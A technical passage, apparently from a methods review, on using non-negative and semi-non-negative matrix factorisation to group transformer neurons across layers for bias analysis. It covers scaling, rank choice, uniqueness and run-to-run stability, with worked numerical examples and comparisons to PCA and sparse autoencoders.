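NMF usually minimises a sum of squared errors. Suppose typical activations are about 0.5 in one layer and 5 in another, and the factorisation is off by 20 per cent in both. The errors are 0.1 and 1, and their squares are 0.01 and 1. The second layer counts a hundred times as much, so the factorisation will fit it well and fit the first poorly.

Such differences do occur. Yang and colleagues found the extreme values concentrated in early and late layers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the cause in Llama 2 7B to blocks where the rows that compute the gate and the up-projection are nearly parallel for certain neurons. When the input points in the same direction as both rows, the gate and the up-projection grow together, and their product grows as the square. The block in the second of the model's 32 layers creates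 the extreme values in the residual stream, and the block in the 31st cancels them.

GPT-2 is worth checking for spikes, even though Yang and colleagues found much more even activations in models without gates. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) reports distinct early-layer spikes in GPT-2 and BERT, and argues that spikes are a general property of transformer language models.

Without a correction, layers with small activations add little to the total error, so the factorisation can fit them badly. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) reports a similar problem in networks trained to reconstruct the weights of other networks. Layers with small weights were reconstructed poorly, because even predicting the mean for every weight in them added little to the total error. Giving each layer a comparable influence on the loss made the error more even, and the study found this step necessary for producing networks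 that worked.

The simplest correction is to divide each layer by its root mean square:

sₗ = √(mean of a² over all neurons and columns of layer l)

If all layers have the same number of neurons, each then contributes the same total to the sum of squares. Relative differences between neurons within a layer don't change. The analyst should remove spikes before calculating sₗ, since a few huge values would inflate it and shrink every ordinary activation in the layer. After the factorisation, multiplying the layer's neuron weights by sₗ returns them to the original units, which is necessary before calculating output vectors or changing activations in the model.

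Dividing each neuron's activations by their root mean square gives neurons with small activations the same weight as the rest. But many of these neurons have small activations because they do nothing of interest on these prompts, and the division amplifies their noise. It also fails for a neuron that is always zero. Subtracting each neuron's average first, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does for its crosscoders, is unsuitable for ordinary NMF because it creates negative numbers.

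For gated blocks, there is a good argument for multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector, giving aᵢ‖vᵢ‖. Doubling a neuron's row in the up-projection and halving its output vector would double its activations without changing the model's behaviour. The raw size of an activation is therefore partly arbitrary, whereas aᵢ‖vᵢ‖ is the size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. An analyst can apply this scaling before dividing each layer by its root mean square.

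No scaling is neutral, and even equalising the layers gives a layer unrelated to the prompts as much influence as one that does most of the processing of them. Scaling also affects where bias appears to be located. Martra and colleagues compared raw activations, so larger activations in the final layer may partly explain why their bias scores were concentrated there. If a component's neurons are in late layers under one scaling and in middle layers under another, the analyst has not reliably located them.

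### One factorisation or one per layer

Let Aₗ be the part of the matrix that belongs to layer l. Stacking the layers means that each has its own neuron weights Wₗ but all share the same coefficients H. The two approaches minimise different totals:

Joint: Σₗ ‖Aₗ − WₗH‖²

Per layer: Σₗ ‖Aₗ − WₗHₗ‖²

With the same number of components, the best per-layer fit is always at least as good as the best stacked fit, because it could use the same H in every layer. A lower per-layer error is therefore not evidence that the layers should be factorised separately.

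Factorising each layer separately is easier because one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 0.6 GB at 10,000 positions and there is no need to rescale between layers. But 20 components in each of 32 layers make 640 to examine, so it is more likely that one will match the bias measure by chance. The analyst also has to work out which components belong together, for example by correlating their strengths across prompts. A joint factorisation gives 20 components that already span the layers.

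Working across layers has some precedent. Shafran and colleagues mention that in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied a form of NMF to transformer representations from several layers, mainly to study linguistic patterns. Yun and colleagues used the vectors that pass between layers, not neuron activations.

A joint factorisation doesn't guarantee groups that span several layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) points out that a feature in a crosscoder can depend entirely on one layer, because the reconstruction error doesn't penalise this. The same is true of NMF. A quick check is to calculate the share of a component's squared weights in each layer, after rescaling. If 95 per cent is in layer 12, the component is effectively a single-layer group.

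*fmxcoders* addresses the problem by hiding random layers from the crosscoder during training while still requiring it to reconstruct all of them, which favours features shared by several layers. NMF has no equivalent setting, but an analyst can use the same idea as a test by holding W fixed, estimating H for new prompts from half of the layers, and measuring how well it predicts the activations in the other half. If a component spans the network, this prediction should be accurate.

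The choice of columns also affects which neurons NMF groups together. Neurons in an early layer may respond at the word "Muslim", while neurons in a later layer respond at "thought", nine tokens later. With one column per token, the two sets are active in different columns, which gives NMF no basis for grouping them. With one averaged column per prompt, they are active in the same column and may form a single component. Averaging can thus reveal a group whose neurons respond at different positions, but it can also merge neurons that respond to the word with neurons that affect how the story continues.

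Even with one column per token, a joint component shows only that its neurons are active together. Early neurons may drive the later ones, or all of them may be responding to something else in the residual stream. A joint factorisation is suited to finding which neurons across the whole model are involved, and factorising a few layers separately is a useful check on the result. If a joint component has much of its weight in layer 12 but nothing similar appears when layer 12 is factorised alone, the component may reflect the stacking and scaling more than the model.

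## Splitting the stacked matrix into components

Once the stacked matrix A is non-negative and its layers are on comparable scales, the analyst chooses a rank k and factorises the matrix into W and H. With m neurons and n columns, W is an m × k matrix and H is a k × n matrix. The usual goal is to make the squared error as small as possible:

minimise ‖A − WH‖² = Σ (Aᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)², where no entry of W or H is negative

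### A worked example

Suppose a model has two layers of two neurons each, and the analyst has recorded one column of activations for each of three prompts. The table gives these activations, then each neuron's weights in a factorisation with k = 2.

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Weight in component 1 | Weight in component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
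| Layer 1, neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, neuron 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2, neuron 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The rows of H are (1, 2, 0) for component 1 and (0, 1, 3) for component 2. Multiplying W by H reproduces every activation exactly.

The first column of W shows that component 1 includes neuron 1 of layer 1 and both neurons of layer 2. The first row of H shows that component 1 is twice as strong on prompt 2 as on prompt 1, and absent on prompt 3.

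Neuron 2 of layer 2 belongs to both components. Its activation of 4 on prompt 2 is the sum of 1 × 2 from component 1 and 2 × 1 from component 2, so the factorisation can separate the roles of a polysemantic neuron.

### The multiplicative updates

With W fixed, the squared error is a convex function of H, so it has no false minima, and the same holds for W with H fixed. It is not convex in both together. Algorithms therefore improve W and H in turn. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give these updates, in which the multiplication and division outside the matrix products work entry by entry:

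H ← H × (WᵀA) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (AHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

In the update for H, WᵀA measures how well each component matches the recorded activations, and WᵀWH measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. Where WᵀA is larger, the ratio of WᵀA to WᵀWH is above 1 and the coefficient grows. Every number involved is non-negative, so no entry can change sign.

For a calculation by hand, take the example again and start from a rough guess. Let the neurons' weights be (2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and let every coefficient be 1. For prompt 1, this guess reconstructs the activations 2, 0, 1 and 1 as 3, 2, 2 and 3, with a squared error of 10. The two matches for component 1 are:

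with the recorded activations: 2×2 + 1×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 6

with the reconstruction: 2×3 + 1×2 + 1×2 + 1×3 = 13

The new coefficient is 6/13, or about 0.46. The same calculation for component 2 gives 5/13, or about 0.38, and the error on prompt 1 falls to 1.27. Updating all three prompts reduces the total error from 36 to 23.8. The update for W then changes the weights of layer 1's neuron 2 from 1 in both components to about 0.75 in component 1 and 0.90 in component 2, which correctly shifts the neuron towards component 2.

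The updates are a form of gradient descent. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to H is WᵀWH − WᵀA. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, which can make an entry of H negative. Lee and Seung instead give each entry its own step size, H/(WᵀWH), and the subtraction simplifies to the multiplicative rule.

These steps aren't small, so they need a proof that they don't overshoot. Take one column of A with W fixed, and call its error F(h), where h holds the column's coefficients. Lee and Seung construct a simpler function G that equals F at the current coefficients hₜ and is never below F anywhere else. Minimising G gives new coefficients for which:

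F(hₙₑw) ≤ G(hₙₑw) ≤ G(hₜ) = F(hₜ)

F is a quadratic function whose curvature comes from the matrix WᵀW. G has the same value and slope as F at hₜ, but its curvature matrix is diagonal, with entries (WᵀWhₜ)꜀/(hₜ)꜀. This means each coefficient can be minimised separately, and the result is exactly the multiplicative update. If v꜀ is the proportional change in coefficient c, the gap between G and F is a positive multiple of:

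Σ (WᵀW)꜀d h꜀ hd (v꜀ − vd)², summed over all pairs of components c and d

No term can be negative because W and h are non-negative, and this non-negativity is part of why the method works. *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a longer guide to the proofs.

The error can stop falling too early even though it never rises. Lin, in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, points out that the proof that it never rises does not guarantee a stationary point, which is a necessary condition for even a local minimum. One difficulty is that multiplication cannot change a weight of zero, even if the neuron belongs in the component. Starting from strictly positive entries helps, and Lin also proposes replacing a zero with a tiny positive number when the gradient shows that the entry should grow. This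 modified version has a proof of convergence, and on one set of face images its error after 50 seconds was only about 1 per cent higher than the original's.

Ecco uses scikit-learn's default algorithm, coordinate descent, which does not have this problem. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Tunnell, DeBruine and Carrier, 2024) describes how each step sets one component's entries to their best values given everything else, then replaces any negative values with zero. An entry at zero can rise again in a later step, but the result is still only a local minimum.

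Lee and Seung also give updates for another measure of error, the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ (A ln(A/WH) − A + WH). This divergence grows in proportion to a layer's activations, not to their square, so it is less sensitive to differences in scale between layers, but the layers still need rescaling.

### Different factors with the same fit

Doubling a column of W and halving the matching row of H leaves WH unchanged. A strength of 2 in H therefore has no meaning on its own, and raw strengths can't be meaningfully compared between components. Analysts usually fix this by scaling every column of W to the same length or sum and adjusting H to match. The order of the components is also arbitrary, but neither ambiguity causes harm once the analyst knows about it.

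A more serious ambiguity changes which neurons are in a component and when it is active. Consider two neurons and a contrast pair. Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 on the Muslim prompt and 1 on the Christian prompt, and neuron 2 has the reverse, so A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], where each inner bracket is a row. All of these factorisations have zero error:

| W | H | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | Both components are active on both prompts |
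| [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]] | [[1.5, 0], [1, 2]] | Component 1 is active only on the Muslim prompt |
| [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]] | [[2, 1], [0, 1.5]] | Component 2 is active only on the Christian prompt |
| [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | Each component is active on only one prompt |

An analyst who happened to get the factorisation in the second row might report a component that responds only to Muslims, but the activations don't support that reading over the others.

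The factorisation is ambiguous because WH equals (WQ)(Q⁻¹H) for any invertible matrix Q. Requiring both new factors to be non-negative rules out most choices of Q, but often not all.

Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, describe the same problem in Swimmer, a set of 256 simple pictures. Every picture has the same backbone and four limbs, each in one of four positions, so the set has 17 natural components, the backbone and 16 limb positions. But NMF with 16 or 17 components returned the 16 limbs with pieces of the backbone attached, and the random starting point affected how the backbone was divided among them.

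Some neurons fire on every prompt in the contrast pairs, perhaps because every prompt is an English sentence about a person. NMF has to account for their activations, and may divide these neurons among the components differently in each run. Finding a neuron in a component that tracks religion is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron is related to religion, and it is worth checking whether the neuron also has a large weight in most other components.

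### When the factors are unique

*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reviews conditions under which the factors are unique apart from order and scale. The simplest is separability, which means that every component is the only active component in at least one column of A. Separability of H alone does not guarantee uniqueness in ordinary NMF, and the early uniqueness results also required a particular pattern of zeros in W.

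The four-neuron example meets these requirements. Only component 1 is active on prompt 1, only component 2 is active on prompt 3, and each component has a neuron that belongs only to it. The example's exact factorisation with two components is therefore unique. No factorisation of [[2, 1], [1, 2]] has such pure cases in both W and H.

A weaker condition is that both factors are "sufficiently scattered". Treat each column of H as a point in a space with one axis per component. The points don't have to reach the axes, but the cone that they span must contain the round cone of all points x for which:

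x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) × ‖x‖

This round cone touches every face of the non-negative region. A further technical requirement excludes borderline cases, and the same conditions apply to the rows of W. Fu and colleagues report that random matrices nearly always satisfy the conditions if each component has at least k − 1 zeros, which seems easy to achieve. Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large problems. A simpler check is whether W and H both contain zeros, since uniqueness requires some in each.

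Barez and colleagues list uniqueness guarantees among the strengths of NMF, but there is reason to doubt that these apply to stacked activations. Every prompt in a contrast pair contains a group term, a topic and ordinary grammar, so a component for one of these may never be active alone. Averaging over a prompt makes this worse because a neuron that fires on only one token gets a positive value for the whole prompt. Using one column per token should leave more zeros in the matrix. Adding prompts that name no group would also help, because they show the template's activity without the group's.

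The theorems also assume that A equals WH exactly, but factorising real activations always leaves some error. Khalafyan and colleagues note that a small change to a matrix can take it out of the known classes of matrices with unique factors. A transformer also may not build its activations by adding non-negative parts, in which case there are no true factors to recover.

Another approach is to add a rule for choosing among factorisations. Fu and colleagues recommend volume minimisation when W has few zeros. This method fixes the total of each row of H, then makes the columns of W enclose the smallest volume. It gives a unique answer if H is sufficiently scattered, even if W has no zeros. For [[2, 1], [1, 2]], it selects the last factorisation in the table, with one component for each prompt. That answer is reproducible only because of the added rule, so it is no better as evidence that the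 model has a separate group of neurons for each religion.

### How principal component analysis differs

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the k perpendicular directions that leave the least squared error. Standard software can compute the best solution, whereas NMF may stop at a local minimum. For [[2, 1], [1, 2]], without the usual step of subtracting averages, PCA gives the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), apart from length and sign. The first is the activity that the two neurons share and the second is the difference between them, which is arguably a better summary of a contrast pair than any of the NMF solutions. But with thousands of neurons, a direction usually gives nearly every neuron a positive or negative weight, so it doesn't pick out a group. PCA also isn't always more reproducible than NMF. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance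 Estimation* (2023) compared methods on different subsets of data from three image classifiers and found PCA highly unstable, while NMF was among the most stable. PCA is still a baseline that is quick to run, and if it tracks the bias measure as well as NMF does, the NMF components need some other justification.

### Choosing the number of components

Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) give a rare example in *TASTY* of how changing k affects NMF across a transformer's layers. They fine-tuned language models to predict how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. They also applied Alammar's method to CodeBERT, a model trained on code, as it processed a "hello world" program in Java. With three components, one was active on the start and end markers, one on whitespace and one on the main body of the code. With eight, separate components appeared for access modifiers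 such as "public", identifier names, parentheses and individual functions.

Moudgalya and colleagues caption this comparison as covering all layers, but elsewhere they describe the activations as coming from the classification head, the part added for fine-tuning. They also warn that NMF solutions are not unique and can differ between runs, but they do not report how much theirs differed. Since they judged the components by eye on one short program, the example usefully illustrates k but gives little evidence of how reliable such components are.

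Minimising the reconstruction error is not a way to choose k, because the best possible error never rises as k increases. With as many components as columns, W can equal A and H can be the identity matrix, which gives a perfect but useless fit. Ecco uses ten components by default and never more than the number of token positions, so it can reach this limit on a very short text. Many analysts plot the error against k and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens, but as Tunnell and colleagues say, this is partly subjective.

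Held-out error is a better guide. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026), a study of visits to library events, used a simple version. For each year in turn, it fitted the components without that year's events, then measured how well those fixed components could reconstruct the missing events. It chose three components, which had low error and high stability. But this version estimates each held-out event's coefficients from the same numbers it then tries to reconstruct, which can still favour a large k.

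Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, avoid this by holding out rows and columns together. In the four-neuron example, an analyst could hold out prompt 1 and neuron 1 of layer 1, then factorise the other three neurons' activations on the other two prompts. Suppose this recovers the same weights as before. The three neurons' activations on prompt 1 then give that prompt's coefficients, (1, 0). The held-out neuron's activations on prompts 2 and 3 give its weights, (2, 0). The predicted activation is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, which matches the true value even though no step used it. With k = 1, the same procedure predicts about 0.29.

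In Owen and Perry's simulations, holding out half the rows and half the columns worked well. They expect smaller hold-outs to tend to select too many components and larger ones too few. Tunnell and colleagues excluded the method from their comparison because earlier studies had found its results unclear or unstable, so repeating it with several random splits is sensible. The analyst should hold out entire templates, as with the discovery and held-out sets.

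Another option is to hide individual entries of A. *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025), a medical imaging study, hid a random 20 per cent of entries and averaged the error over ten runs for each k. By Tunnell and colleagues' operation counts, a standard way of handling the missing entries multiplies the computation by about k + 1, or 21 for 20 components. That is a lot of extra computation for a matrix with hundreds of thousands of rows. Hiding single entries also leaves the other prompt in each contrast pair visible, which makes the hidden value too easy to predict.

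Stability across runs can also help in choosing the rank, k. Tunnell and colleagues ran the factorisation from many random starting points and found that runs with similar total errors could have very different errors at individual entries. These differences shrank at certain ranks, which they call "islands of stability" and suggest treating as ranks of interest. Their method can propose several values of k, which suits language better than assuming a single correct value.

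Khalafyan and colleagues choose the number of components, k, with a rule that can be adapted to neurons fairly easily. The estimate is the smallest k for which each neuron's share of the total activation on each prompt lies between the lowest and highest shares that the components give that neuron. On two sets of face photographs, the rule gave 26 and 30 components, and components found near those ranks were stable across starting points and under weak noise. These results are encouraging, but on the Swimmer pictures the rule gave 14, below the 17 needed for an exact fit. Nobody appears to have tested it on a language model's activations.

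None of these criteria takes bias into account, so the k that is best for reconstruction may still be too low to separate the demographic groups. The analyst also cannot start with a small k and build on the result, because raising k in NMF can change all the existing components, whereas PCA keeps them and adds new ones. The best approach is probably to use held-out error and stability to find a plausible range, then report results for several values, such as 10, 20 and 40, since a link to bias that appears at only one value of k deserves little confidence.

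### Starting points and sparsity

Ecco starts the factorisation from random numbers, but it fixes the random seed at 0 and stops after at most 500 iterations. Running it twice on the same matrix therefore gives the same components, even if a different seed would give different ones. To test whether the components are stable, the analyst has to change the seed in the code.

The same mistake can be less obvious. Earlier work had reported that one type of sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a sparse sum of many learned directions, was unusually stable across seeds. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that both runs had started from identical directions, so their agreement did not test whether different starting points lead to the same result. NMF users face the same problem if they start every run from the same PCA-like decomposition, an option in scikit-learn.

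A sparsity penalty pushes small weights and coefficients towards zero, which makes components easier to read. Lin describes a version that adds δ times the sum of all entries of W and H to half the squared error. The only change to the multiplicative updates is an extra δ in the denominator. In the hand calculation, δ = 2 would change component 1's new coefficient from 6/13 to 6/15, or 0.40. Penalising H alone doesn't work unless the analyst fixes the scale of W, because the algorithm can shrink H and enlarge W without changing the fit.

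A sparsity penalty can also make a component look group-specific. With each component scaled to minimise its penalty, the entries of W and H for [[2, 1], [1, 2]] add up to about 6.93 in the first and last factorisations in the table, and 6.69 in the two where only one component is exclusive to a prompt. The penalty is therefore lower when one component is exclusive, but it is the same whether that component is exclusive to the Muslim prompt or the Christian prompt. If a component becomes exclusive to one group only after the analyst adds a penalty, the penalty is the more likely explanation.

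### Matching components across runs

Because the order of components is arbitrary, component 5 in one run may correspond to component 2 in another. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two columns of W:

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

Cosine similarity ignores scale and equals 1 when two components contain the same neurons in the same proportions. *Aligned Training* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, pairs each direction with its nearest neighbour in the other run. Two components can then share a neighbour, which would hide the loss of one of them. *PhysSAE* (2026) instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm is the better choice for NMF, where the number of components, k, is small and the calculation is quick.

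Comparing only the neuron weights in W can make a component look more stable than it is. In the first two rows of the table of factorisations, component 1 consists of neuron 1 alone, so the cosine between its two versions is exactly 1. Yet its coefficients are (2, 1) in one version, where it is active on both prompts, and (1.5, 0) in the other, where it is active on only one. *PhysSAE* also compares where matched features are active, and a study of bias should do the same with the rows of H.

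Cosines between non-negative vectors also need a suitable baseline. Two unrelated vectors with many entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, because the terms of their dot product cannot cancel. *PhysSAE* uses random Gaussian vectors for reference, but these contain negative numbers and would give a cosine near zero, which is too easy for NMF components to beat. One alternative is to shuffle each component's weights among the neurons of the same layer and repeat the matching. Neurons that are active on every prompt can still inflate the similarity, so checking the cosines between unmatched components also helps.

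Sparse autoencoders give some idea of what to expect. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the autoencoders' features recur across seeds, and that frequent, clear features are more stable than rare ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained them in the same way on GPT-2 and on a version with random weights. A large share of features was stable for the trained model, but the share was much smaller for the random one. These percentages don't carry over to NMF, which has far fewer components, but a component linked to a single religion could well be among the rarer, less stable ones.

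A reasonable test is to run the factorisation 20 times with different seeds and again with some templates left out, then count how often each component reappears with similar weights and coefficients. A component that appears in 19 of the 20 runs is worth scoring against the bias measure, but the analyst shouldn't choose one that appears in only six just because one of those runs had the lowest error.

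## Handling negative activations with semi-NMF

Semi-NMF can factorise a gated model's activations without the clipping of negative values or splitting of each neuron into two rows that ordinary NMF requires. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, kept the approximation A ≈ WH and the non-negative H, but let the entries of A and W take either sign. Each component is then a group of neurons whose activations change together, some up and some down, and its strength on a prompt is still zero or more.

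They motivate the method with k-means clustering, which assigns each column of A to one of k cluster centres. If the columns of W are the centres and each column of H has a single 1 marking the cluster of the matching column of A, with zeros elsewhere, then WH approximates A by replacing each column with its cluster centre. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative numbers in H, so a prompt's column can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

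### The two updates

The table shows the activations of three neurons on three prompts and their exact semi-NMF into two components. The rows of H are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3).

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Weight in component 1 | Weight in component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Component 1 raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2, while component 2 raises neurons 2 and 3. Clipping would have set both of neuron 2's negative activations to zero.

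As in ordinary NMF, the algorithm improves W and H in turn. With H fixed, W has no sign constraint, so ordinary least squares gives the best W in one step:

W ← AHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹

For neuron 2, the dot products of its activations with the two rows of H are −3 and 8. Its weights therefore solve 5w₁ + 2w₂ = −3 and 2w₁ + 10w₂ = 8, where 5, 2 and 10 are the entries of HHᵀ. The solution is w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, as in the table.

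The update for H is multiplicative, which keeps the coefficients non-negative. Let [X]⁺ be a matrix X with its negative entries set to zero, and let [X]⁻ hold the sizes of those negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. Then, entry by entry:

H ← H × √( ([WᵀA]⁺ + [WᵀW]⁻H) / ([WᵀA]⁻ + [WᵀW]⁺H) )

The fraction's numerator contains the terms that increase the coefficient, and its denominator contains those that decrease it.

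Suppose W is already correct and both coefficients for prompt 2 start at 1. For component 1, the fraction is (9 + 1)/(0 + 5) = 2, so the coefficient rises to √2, or about 1.41. For component 2, the fraction is 9/10, so the coefficient falls to √0.9, or about 0.95. The squared error on prompt 2 drops from 5 to about 1.7. At the correct values, 2 and 1, both fractions equal 1 and the coefficients stop changing.

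Ding and colleagues prove that neither update can increase the error. But Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that the update for H has the usual faults of multiplicative rules. It can't move a coefficient away from zero, it may stop before reaching a stationary point, and its denominator is sometimes zero. They prefer coordinate descent, which sets one row of H at a time to its best values and replaces any negative ones with zero. Each step takes about as much computation, and the method converges faster.

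### How little the sign rule does

Ordinary NMF tends to produce parts because its components cannot cancel each other. In semi-NMF, one component can add 3 to a neuron's activation and another can subtract 3, so this reason to expect parts no longer applies.

Requiring non-negative coefficients hardly restricts the fit. Gillis and Kumar prove that any unconstrained factorisation with k components has an equivalent semi-NMF with k + 1. The extra component is minus the sum of the others, so all the components add up to zero. Adding the same number to every coefficient in a column of H therefore leaves WH unchanged. If the lowest coefficient in a column is −3, adding 3 to each makes them all non-negative. Ding and colleagues also found little difference on a small five-by-seven table of mixed signs, where semi-NMF with two components had an error of 0.27944 and the best unconstrained fit had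 0.27940.

The two fits can be equally good with the same number of components. This happens when the columns of the best unconstrained fit all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. Non-negative tables nearly always meet this condition. For these tables, Gillis and Kumar doubt that semi-NMF adds anything to a simple transformation of the unconstrained fit, which PCA without centring gives. Semi-NMF is therefore a poor choice for clipped activations. Contrast pairs probably meet the condition too, even in gated models, because prompts that share most of their words should have broadly similar activations.

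Plain semi-NMF on stacked activations may produce PCA in another form. Gillis and Kumar suggest adding structure to the factors, such as sparsity.

### Semi-NMF on language models

In a study published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Shafran and colleagues make the neuron weights sparse with a winner-take-all rule. At each fitting step, they keep only the largest 1 per cent of a component's weights by absolute value and set the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons in each component. They keep 5 per cent in GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons.

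They chose 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They recorded the activations at each token of these 200 sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, then factorised the activations from each selected layer separately with k = 100, 200, 300 and 400.

Starting from k-means clusters instead of random numbers made little difference to the quality of the components, but it reduced the average number of iterations from about 3,300 to about 1,500. The paper's main text swaps the distributions for the two matrices, which would make some starting coefficients negative. Anyone repeating the work should follow the appendix, which draws the starting coefficients from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

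To assign a concept to a component, they gave GPT-4o-mini the passages where its coefficients were highest and asked for a description. The concepts in Llama included the word "resonate", establishing or implementing something, and historical documentation. For later layers, their steering tests instead used a description based on the words that the component's output vector makes more or less likely.

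The concept detection test checks whether a component responds to its concept in new text. GPT-4o-mini wrote five sentences that express the concept and five on unrelated topics. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activations. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for the concept sentences to the average for the unrelated ones. More than three quarters of the components scored above zero.

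The steering test checks whether a component can change what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the opening "I think that" and amplified the component in each direction at seven strengths. They sampled eight continuations per setting, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for expressing the concept and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the component's best setting. On 50 examples, GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.8).

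The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B at two levels of sparsity.

| Test | Layers | 1 per cent of neurons kept | 10 per cent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | 0, 6, 12, 18, 25, 31 | 2.99, 1.67, 0.81, 2.35, 1.89, 0.48 | 2.51, 1.78, 1.03, 1.86, 1.98, 0.51 |
| Steering and fluency | 0, 8, 16, 23, 31 | 0.10, 0.27, 0.31, 0.45, 0.31 | 0.05, 0.23, 0.23, 0.34, 0.27 |

With natural logarithms, a detection score of 2.99 corresponds to a ratio of about 20, and a score of 0.48 to about 1.6. The ratio can be very large when the similarity to neutral sentences is close to zero, so the high scores need some caution. The steering scores are low in absolute terms, with a best layer average of 0.45 out of 2, and vary widely between components.

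Shafran and colleagues say that keeping 1 per cent works best on both tests. It was better for steering at every layer, but keeping 10 per cent gave higher detection scores at four of the six layers. They did not report results without the winner-take-all rule, so it's unclear how much of the method's success depends on sparsity.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders and difference-in-means

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). They took 100 random features per layer from public SAEs trained on the outputs of feed-forward blocks. They also trained their own SAEs, limited to 100 features, on the same 200 sentences they used for semi-NMF.

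For steering, they also tested difference-in-means. This method averages the model's representations over 72 sentences that express a concept, then subtracts the average over 72 neutral sentences. It is supervised because someone has to choose the concept first.

In concept detection, semi-NMF did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it beat the SAEs trained on the same sentences. In steering, it outperformed both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma, and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means. The results for GPT-2 cover detection only. Shafran and colleagues plot these comparisons but don't tabulate the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

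The set-up may have favoured semi-NMF. Two hundred sentences is very little data for training an SAE. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs to find good settings, and they acknowledge that the small dataset made training less stable. The public SAEs were trained on far more data, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the sentences used to fit the semi-NMF components and those used to test them, so components fitted to its style of writing may have had an advantage over features learned from ordinary text.

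The comparison with difference-in-means may not carry over to contrast pairs either. Shafran and colleagues attribute the method's weaker results to unrelated content in the concept sentences, which also enters the average. Their neutral sentences covered different topics, so the subtraction could not remove that content. The two prompts in a contrast pair share nearly all their words, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the unrelated content. Difference-in-means could therefore do much better on contrast pairs, and it is simple enough that any study using semi-NMF should report it as a baseline.

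A larger comparison, on image models, gave mixed results. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) tested semi-NMF against seven types of SAE and several other methods. For each pair of components, three AI judges chose the one whose most strongly activating images were more coherent. On the vision model DINOv2, semi-NMF won 78 per cent of its comparisons, more than any other method, and the best SAE won 57 per cent. But the semi-NMF components reproduced only 57 per cent of the variance in the activations, while five of the seven SAEs reproduced 85 to 90 per cent. On a second vision model, semi-NMF won only 47 per cent of its comparisons and ranked below six of the SAEs.

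Bağcı and colleagues also classify semi-NMF as unstable across repeated runs. They used eight times as many components as the layer had dimensions, so a factorisation with 20 components might behave differently. Still, the DINOv2 result shows that components can look very coherent while leaving out a large part of the activity. If a model's bias depends on small differences between prompts, those differences could easily be in the part left out.

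Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small-scale evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited. Shafran and Geva are among the survey's authors, so this assessment doesn't come from a rival group. It seems fair, because the published results make semi-NMF a reasonable choice for a few hundred prompts, where an SAE would be hard to train, but don't show that it finds better features in general.

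### Components that share neurons

Shafran and colleagues also found that related components have many neurons in common. They factorised activations from 200 sentences about days, months and other units of time, then counted the strongest neurons that each pair of components shared. The components for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons and had little overlap with randomly chosen components. The Saturday and Sunday components shared more neurons with each other than with those for the other days.

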